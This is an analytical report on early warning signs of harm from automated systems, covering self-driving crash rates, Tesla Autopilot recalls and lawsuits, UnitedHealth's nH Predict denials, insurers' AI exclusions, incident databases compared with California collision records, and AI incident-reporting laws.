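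Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before the California hearing in June 2026. Waymo drove about 150 million miles in the year to March. Even if all 927 crashes had been Waymo's, it would have had about one every 160,000 miles, and Tesla's crash rate would still be almost three times as high. Because Tesla had only 14 crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, but even the lowest rate in that range is higher than Waymo's.

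The comparison is rough, because Tesla's mileage is an estimate and some of these crashes will have been other drivers' fault. Outsiders couldn't check which ones, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the crash descriptions. Waymo's descriptions are public. Tesla's employees on board may also have prevented some crashes, which would make the software look better than it was. In January 2026 Tesla began to offer some rides without an employee on board.

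That decision resembles Uber's in the autumn of 2017, because both companies took a person out of the car while their own figures were still poor. It doesn't prove danger, since every company that succeeds must remove the last person at some point. Waymo did so with passengers on board in 2020 and has driven 270 million miles since then. Before a company removes the person, regulators could ask it to publish its mileage and a crash rate that others can check. Neither Uber nor Tesla had published one, and Cruise's first comparison, in April 2023, covered miles that its cars had already driven with nobody at the wheel.

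### What each sign flagged

| Sign | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent disengagements | Yes, 12 months before the death | No | No |
| City complaints about stranded cars | Not applicable | Yes, 9 months before the dragging | Yes |
| Rising number of crashes | Yes, according to Miller's email | Yes, in August 2023 | Yes, but the rate fell |
| Traffic violations that outsiders recorded | Yes, 15 months before | Yes | Yes, before the recall |

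Disengagements gave no false alarm about Waymo, but they also gave no warning about Cruise. City complaints pointed to problems at both companies, although Waymo's cars, a nuisance when stranded, injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. Three companies are too few to estimate a positive predictive value, and two of them are in the table because they failed.

Traffic violations may be the most useful of the four, because they are visible from the street and happen before anyone gets hurt. When an Uber self-driving car ran a red light in December 2016, the company gave a wrong account of what its software had done for the first time. A company could not improve its rate of violations per mile by redefining what counts as a violation. Since January 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice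 carries no set penalty, and officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department mostly relies on companies to forward notices about their own cars.

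## Tesla Autopilot and UnitedHealth: complaints, lawsuits and insurance as warning signs

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars do not cover Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed of a private car while its owner remains the driver. For years outsiders had to judge it as they would any consumer product, by signs such as complaints, accident inquiries and lawsuits. The same goes for nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used to estimate how long elderly patients need care after leaving hospital. Liability insurers have a financial reason to spot failures in such products early, and since late 2025 some have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

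### Autopilot from the first death to the recall

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It combines cruise control that maintains a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time.

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing the driver. It was the first known death in the United States with the system switched on. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver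 stop paying attention for so long.

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA, which can order a recall, had already taken a more favourable view. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed its investigation that January, reports no defect, no complaints about the 43,781 cars it covered, and a crash rate that fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. Its investigators thought lapses of attention longer than seven seconds were uncommon but foreseeable. Tesla had also started to switch Autopilot off for the rest of a trip if the driver ignored its warnings.

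In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot to the roads they were designed for, and to find a better check on drivers' attention than sensing a hand on the wheel. Tesla responded to the findings by saying that Autopilot significantly improves safety (Fortune, 2017). The other five carmakers replied to the recommendations, but Tesla still had not replied four years later (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). In 2020, after another death, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*).

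NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, 46 times as many as the first investigation covered. Tesla's remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver.

For the second investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

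NHTSA could determine how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. In 2017 the agency had found that most crashes developed in under four seconds. Fourteen people died in the frontal crashes, all after the NTSB had made its recommendations.

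### The 40% that nobody could check

NHTSA published its 40% figure without the underlying data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017. NHTSA promised an answer by mid-April but sent none, and the firm sued in June. The agency refused the request only after the suit, saying that releasing the data was likely to harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm received the data 641 days after its request and published *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

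NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 crashes over 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million. But for 8,881 cars, Tesla had supplied only the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it, and NHTSA left out the miles in between. Most of the missing miles belonged to cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer, so the "before" mileage was too small and the early crash rate looked too high.

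Tesla's data gave the exact mileage at installation for only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total. Their crash rate rose after installation from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, or 59%. That isn't good evidence of danger either, because the firm that did the re-analysis doubted the data, which implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash, and both calculations covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The re-analysis did show that the official reassurance, which had stood for two years, had no sound basis.

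In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven with driver-assistance systems on. Seven years later NHTSA still could not calculate a crash rate for Autopilot. Tesla usually gets an automatic report of a crash only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States.

### Why owners rarely complained

Owner complaints are the traditional way NHTSA discovers defects, but they were of little use for Autopilot. Owners had reported only 12 of the 467 crashes (2.6%). Tesla supplied 259, and 421 came from press coverage or a 2021 federal crash-reporting order (many crashes had more than one source). Tesla found only nine warranty claims that might be related, from two million cars.

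There were probably no complaints because a driver who looked away before a crash has little reason to blame the car and good reason not to write to the government about it. Complaints are a useful warning of failing brakes because owners notice the problem and feel wronged. For a product that encourages people to relax too much, the absence of complaints is very weak evidence of safety, yet in 2017 NHTSA listed it among the results of an investigation that found no defect.

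Tesla's weak driver monitoring was visible much earlier, but in 2017 Mercedes, BMW, Audi, Volvo and Infiniti also sold cars that judged attention by touch on the steering wheel, and none of them has had a comparable recall. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak monitoring with a system that did more of the driving and resisted the driver's own steering. Flagging every carmaker with weak monitoring would have raised several false alarms. Flagging failure to answer the NTSB would have singled out Tesla, though with only six companies this could be luck.

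### Who is responsible, the driver or Tesla?

Tesla has consistently held that the driver is responsible. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, with hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla wrote that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and was recalling the cars voluntarily to settle the matter.

Tesla's argument worked in court for years. The company won two trials in California in 2023, the second six weeks before the recall. Someone who followed only the verdicts that autumn would have concluded that Autopilot was sound.

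Tesla's first large defeat in court came over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot at about 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

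Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled by that autumn.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the best case for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other trade groups. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, and the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies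 that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that the braking would have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

The Chamber's argument is strong on braking, where the trade-off is real, but weaker on the other two points. Nineteen months before the crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla to restrict where Autopilot worked and to monitor drivers better, and Cadillac was already selling a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head. It is harder to say whether either measure would have stopped a man with his foot on the accelerator, and the jury's decision to assign 67% of the fault to the driver suggests that it saw this difficulty.

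The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

### Why verdicts come late, and what comes sooner

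The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash and 20 months after the recall. The federal case began in 2021. The two sides spent most of the next four years exchanging evidence in discovery and arguing about which claims could go to trial. In June 2025, Judge Bloom dismissed two of the claims and let the rest proceed (Fortune, 2025).

Plaintiffs also have to build their own technical case, because federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. In 2017 the NTSB warned that only Tesla could read the data its cars recorded. The Washington Post reported that a specialist working for the plaintiffs in the Benavides case recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

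Fortune notes that crash suits against Tesla often end in dismissal or a settlement, and settlements are usually confidential. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that when the Benavides trial began, Autopilot had featured in more than a dozen American deaths without one significant finding of liability. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and accepting it would have ended the case without a verdict. The number of verdicts therefore depends heavily on how much companies are willing to pay to avoid them.

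Earlier stages of a lawsuit can be more useful. A complaint is public on the day someone files it, as with the suits over the TruDi surgical system, but it contains only one side's allegations. Court orders are better, since the judge has seen evidence from both sides. In November 2023, about four weeks before the recall, a Florida state judge found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). The ruling allowed a claim for punitive damages in the case of another driver who died when his Tesla went under a truck. An appeals court overturned it in 2025.

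The lawsuit over public records was the most useful warning. It led to no damages against any company, but five years before the recall it showed that the main official evidence for Autopilot's safety was unsound.

| Sign | Date | Time from the recall | Same sign without a recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US death | May 2016 | 91 months before | Unknown |
| NTSB recommendations | September 2017 | 75 months before | Yes, at five other carmakers |
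| Re-analysis of the 40% figure | February 2019 | 58 months before | Unknown |
| Second NHTSA investigation | August 2021 | 28 months before | Yes, the first one closed without a recall |
| Florida judge's order | November 2023 | 4 weeks before | Unknown |
| Benavides verdict | August 2025 | 20 months after | Not applicable |

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened a new inquiry into whether the recall's software update had worked, citing 20 more crashes.

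### nH Predict and the denial of nursing care

About half of Americans on Medicare are in Medicare Advantage plans, which the government pays private insurers to run. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, which makes nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will stay by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

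The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that insurers were using the prediction to cut off payment. Citing internal documents, it reported that naviHealth's managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. That November, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

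UnitedHealth said that the suit had no merit, that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers plan, and that physicians decide on denials under Medicare's rules. Like Tesla, the company says a person was in charge. Both disputes are also about how freely that person could disagree with the machine.

A Senate subcommittee began an inquiry into UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS in May 2023, and its Democratic staff published the results in October 2024. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. These figures mostly concern permission to start care, whereas nH Predict estimates how long care should last. UnitedHealth was automating other parts of its reviews in the same years, so the rise is better evidence of a change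 in policy than of a fault in one program.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to go ahead. He excused the families from the usual legal requirement to complete every stage of appeal first. The case then moved into discovery, which may show how often staff overruled the program.

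### Did appeals warn earlier than the lawsuit?

Appeals data gave about five years' warning of the problems at UnitedHealth, but the warning was vague. In September 2018 the health department's inspector general reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. That figure covered the whole industry and came years before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. By 2022 the share was 83%, according to the health research group KFF.

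Because reversal rates are high across insurers, a high rate can't be used to identify the insurer with the problem. It is also a poor measure of how many denials are wrong, because so few people appeal. The inspector general found that people appealed 1% of denials, and KFF's figure for 2022 was about 10%. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal ten, and the insurer reverses nine. The reversal rate is 90%, but only nine of the 1,000 denials are known to be wrong. The other 990 could all be right or all be wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

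Checking a random sample avoids this problem. In April 2022 the inspector general published a review of denials from June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's own coverage rules. That rate is serious, though far below the 90% "error rate" in the lawsuit. Denials of nursing care may well be wrong more often than average.

| Sign | Date | Time from Medicare's new rule, April 2023 |
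|---|---|---|
| Insurers reverse 75% of appealed denials | September 2018 | 55 months before |
| Sample finds 13% of denials wrong | April 2022 | 12 months before |
| STAT's first investigation of the program | March 2023 | 3 weeks before |
| Lawsuit | November 2023 | 7 months after |
| Senate staff publish denial rates | October 2024 | 18 months after |

The rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to apply the same coverage criteria as ordinary Medicare and to consider each patient's circumstances. Medicare officials later told insurers that an algorithm's prediction is not enough by itself to end a patient's care.

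The doubling of UnitedHealth's denial rate would have singled the company out. UnitedHealth had the data from 2022, but the public saw it only because senators asked. Since 2026, Medicare has required insurers to publish their denial and reversal rates every year. But these rates combine all services, so millions of routine approvals for scans could still hide a jump in refusals of nursing care.

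### What insurers' exclusions mean

Autopilot's dangers did not show up in insurers' claims data, although liability insurers should be good at noticing new dangers because they pay when a policyholder's product or mistake hurts someone. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which pools American car insurers' claims, found in 2018 that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims and no significant difference in injury claims. That may well be right, since a system can prevent many minor collisions and still contribute to a few deaths, which are too rare to affect the average.

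For most other kinds of AI, insurers have had no separate data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual position as "silent coverage": an ordinary policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, so the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Insurers faced the same problem with hacking. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports on a study by the broker WTW, which makes this comparison and notes that the ambiguity over cyber cover shrank quickly once claims arrived.

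In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI.

Insurers may be excluding AI because they have seen danger that regulators have missed. A more mundane possibility is that they lack the records of past losses they need to set a price. If they were reacting to danger, they would exclude particular uses, starting with those that had already hurt people. If they lacked data, they would exclude the whole new technology and go on covering older systems with a claims history.

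The second prediction fits better. Verisk's exclusions apply to generative AI however the customer uses it, but neither Autopilot nor nH Predict is generative AI. Car insurers still cover Teslas despite the deaths NHTSA has listed, so software with documented harm stays insured while a newer technology with a much shorter record is excluded.

History also suggests that insurers tend to add exclusions after losses. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, notes that they excluded pollution and asbestos in the late 1980s, terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2002. Each exclusion came too late to warn of the event that prompted it, but the virus exclusions were in place well over a decade before Covid-19 closed businesses around the world. An exclusion written after a small disaster can therefore be an early sign of a larger one.

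Missing data is not the only reason to exclude AI losses from insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a single fault could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. More years of ordinary claims would not make that risk easier to insure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer much more AI cover, but even they recommend excluding losses from a failure at one of the model suppliers for now. Such an exclusion is a sign that many customers share the same risk.

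Surveys of underwriters, who decide which risks to insure, are harder to interpret. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues conclude that underwriters are underestimating the risk. But the first survey covered AI in general and the second covered autonomous agents, its newest and least familiar form, so both groups could be right. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the gap looking wide.

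Insurers have their own interests in what counts as a failure. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of the country's property and casualty insurance, signed the Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla.

New AI insurance policies may be a better indicator than exclusions. Kenneally lists a small group of sellers. They include Munich Re and Armilla, which guarantee that a model will perform as promised, and Hiscox and QBE, which have added cover for some AI risks. An insurer that deliberately takes on such a risk has to ask how well the system works. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices partly on test results, because the technology changes faster than claims can accumulate. The price of cover could then rise for one product and fall for another, whereas a blanket exclusion treats all products the same.

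Insurers can also enforce precautions. Kenneally credits them with speeding up the adoption of multi-factor authentication, a second login step, by requiring it of customers who wanted cyber cover. No equally simple precaution exists for AI yet. Kenneally compared 11 security measures that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 kinds of AI threat and judged that, on average, the measures left about 78% of the risk unaddressed. This is one expert's estimate, made without claims data because hardly any were available.

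## AI incident databases compared with mandatory crash records

Insurers have few claims records for AI, and regulators and researchers have little more data. Many of them turn to public lists of incidents compiled mainly from the news. The number of listed incidents has risen steeply, and writers on AI policy often cite this as evidence that adoption is outrunning oversight. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a list against better data, because California requires companies to report their test cars' collisions and mileage.

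### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Volunteers submit news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors decide what qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, about 40 each. The yearly total therefore depends partly on how active about a hundred people are, and some of them now use keyword alerts and language models to search for cases.

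The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated list, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. By spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference is double counting, because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window and a follow-up story a week later can become a new incident.

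Before a harm reaches either list, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell a reporter. The story then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. A shocking chatbot reply in English gets through all of this easily, but when a credit-scoring model marks down certain postcodes in a poor country, probably nobody notices the harm or recognises that AI was involved.

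Small changes at each stage compound. If half of all cases pass each of the six stages, 1.6% of harms reach the database. If the share rises to 58% at every stage, 3.8% reach it, and the count grows about 2.4 times with no change in the number of harms. That is as large as the increase between 2023 and 2025.

### The counts since 2023

The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to successive editions of the Stanford AI Index. These totals are provisional because the database keeps adding cases to earlier years, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD monitor's monthly count has also risen, reaching a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

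Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite all three yearly figures as a sign of "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity". They argue that the counts badly understate the harm, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the legal thresholds for reporting are high. Both points are probably true, but they only explain why each year's count is too low. The rise from year to year could still come from wider use or fuller reporting.

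In the same paper, Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after launch. This is better evidence than an incident count because it measures oversight directly.

### Press reports against collision reports

In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues tested how much can be learned about self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database. They made monthly counts of the database's 75 incidents involving such cars since 2014, drawn from 565 news reports, and of 793 collision reports that companies had filed with California's DMV. They say the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

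| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most cases in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months with no cases | 54% | None |
| Turning points | Feb 2021, Oct 2022, Nov 2024 | Apr 2020, Feb 2021, Dec 2021, Aug 2023, Nov 2024 |
| After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 | Count rose | Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none |

Abraham and colleagues first measured the correlation between the two series, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 if they had no linear relationship. It was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). In case press coverage lagged, they also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, with the press two months behind, was 0.199, or 4% of the variation, and even that was not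 statistically significant.

Next they sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, borrowed from how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases are, in order, no recorded incidents, rare incidents, rapid expansion, "endemic" incidents (a steady level) with or without effective controls, which count as two phases, and rare incidents under control. A fixed rule assigns the phase based on how high the month's count is for that series and whether the count has been rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months.

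Whether 15.3% is good depends on how often they would agree by luck. Two doctors who each call 90% of patients healthy, at random, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Here chance alone would give 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. In months, the two series agreed 13 times out of 85, when luck would have produced about eight.

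The rule itself accounts for some of this disagreement. It puts months with no cases in the first phase, and the database had none in 46 of the 85 months. California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39 months, the two sources agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. Counting only those 39 months raises kappa to roughly 0.15, which is still poor.

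The last check compared turning points, the months when the typical level of a series shifted. Two of the three in the press series matched turning points in California's collision reports, which had five, but this may be coincidence. Every turning point in both series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month. If so, there were about 14 candidate dates, and three picked at random would match at least two of California's five about a quarter of the time.

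Some of the mismatch arises because the two sources cover different events. California's reports cover collisions involving test cars in one state. The database's cases come from several places and include some involving Teslas with a human driver, as well as a 2021 entry about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software, which isn't a collision. The same problem is much larger for anyone who uses the database's yearly totals to judge whether AI is getting more dangerous, because those totals mix cars with chatbots and deepfakes.

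### What the mileage adds

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures to turn the database's count into a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, test cars drove 23.4 million miles in the state and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, about 1.1 over the whole period. Abraham and colleagues suggest that fleet growth explains the number of incidents better than rising danger does.

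The p-value for that decline is 0.274. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong, up or down, would appear about 27% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with both a large fall in the rate and no fall.

The rate is also rough because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The mileage comes from the DMV's disengagement reports, which left out deployed cars, so it probably understates Waymo's driving in 2023 and 2024. The rate would have fallen faster if those miles had been included.

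Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula applied to press reports can establish how risky a technology has become. They propose that expert panels declare the phase instead, based on the incident data and their knowledge of the industry. Health agencies did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts.

They tried the method themselves, using the database's reports but leaving out Tesla, and picked out three events that changed the level of risk in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. The choices are sensible, but they were made by people who had already seen the collision record, so they don't show that a panel without it would have picked the same events. A fairer trial would give the press reports to experts who have not seen the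 DMV's data. It would cost little, though experts who know the industry will remember what happened to Cruise.

Labels also depend on judgement. In a second case study, of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), the six-phase rule classed the period since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues overrode the rule and called the period unmitigated, because they knew of no intervention that had lastingly reduced the risk. They were probably right, but a government that wanted to look successful could change a label from unmitigated to mitigated.

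### Dividing incidents by usage

Most AI has no equivalent of miles driven. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues tried to build one for "frontier" AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, by comparing two indices that both start at 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and two sets of company figures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on content removed or reported and accounts banned. The usage index averages five: users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other four mostly reflect consumers.

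By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80% since 2023. Williams and Scurrell concluded nearly the opposite, although both papers use the same incident database.

Trout and colleagues checked whether any one source explained the fall in the ratio by recalculating it without each source in turn. The ratio still fell in all nine versions, to between 0.11 and 0.31. When they dropped two sources at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 versions. It rose sharply in the version without the database and the lawsuits, where the incident side relied on the companies' own disclosures. They attribute the rise largely to missing data, since the companies published almost nothing comparable for 2023.

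Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Three yearly figures can't formally establish a trend. The incident index mixes harms that happened, harms that companies prevented and harms that plaintiffs allege. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which pushes the index up, but businesses also have reason to hide failures, which keeps it down. The ratio also leaves out severity, and the researchers think the most severe incidents are getting worse.

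They list as a possible bias that journalists report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and this is more damaging than they allow. It would lower the ratio even if the systems were no safer. Leaving out one or two sources does little to expose the bias, because lawsuits also lag behind use, sometimes by years.

The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and ChatGPT messages 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell about 12%. Better detection may have raised the count and hidden a larger improvement. Still, the estimates range from 12% in one year to 80% in two, so they depend heavily on the measure. The decline itself is more believable than its estimated size, because incidents would have had to grow nearly twentyfold in two years to keep up with use.

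Mengesha and colleagues could use a better denominator because they asked a narrower question, how often chatbots respond badly when American users talk about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to all the main chatbots. For the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's own test results, which improved sharply in the second half of 2025.

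| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 |

The number of bad responses rose by two thirds while their share nearly halved. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the table's estimates, which run to millions, are probably too high. Its figures may also not hold for other companies, particularly those whose chatbots play characters for teenagers. Allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the rest of their simulations, the trends were too close to flat to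 classify.

The last two rows of the table show that the press counts can mislead. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, but most were lawsuits, duplicates or general articles about the danger, leaving only four separate cases over the two years.

### How early a database could warn

Outsiders can easily monitor a public database, but incidents are slow to appear in it. Self-driving incidents entered the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days after they happened. The delay is shorter for deepfake cases, with a median of one day since 2021.

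Adjusting for exposure may give earlier warning. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of deepfake incidents by a proxy for the number of people able to make deepfakes, based on how many users had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, while the raw count surged only in 2023. But they identified the jump using data through September 2025, so nobody could have seen it that clearly in 2022.

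Individual entries did provide early warning about Cruise. The database lists a Cruise collision that injured several people in June 2022, 16 months before one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. But it has also listed Waymo since 2016, and Waymo went on to build the best safety record in the industry. An entry therefore shows that a company is driving a lot, and is little help in predicting whether it will fail.

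### Which laws require incident reports

Reporting laws could replace counts of press reports with something closer to California's collision record. Few such laws exist apart from rules for particular products, such as the federal crash-reporting order and the FDA's adverse event system. As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents as such, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

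| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly makers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 |
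| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events | January 2027 |

The start date for incident reporting under the EU's AI Act is uncertain because of an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover now start on August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the delay as applying to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty, Article 73, is in a different chapter, so the amendment did not formally postpone it. But those three sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and without them the reporting duty has almost nothing to apply to.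 Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the duties of the postponed regime.

Even then, the rules will not cover many existing systems. Orrick notes that the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital or bank could therefore use an older product for years without its maker having to file reports under Article 73.

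The American state laws are even narrower, and cover events so rare that a year's total will often be zero. Neither state has to publish the reports. In the EU, reports go to national authorities or to the European Commission's AI Office, depending on the system, and no one is required to combine or publish them.

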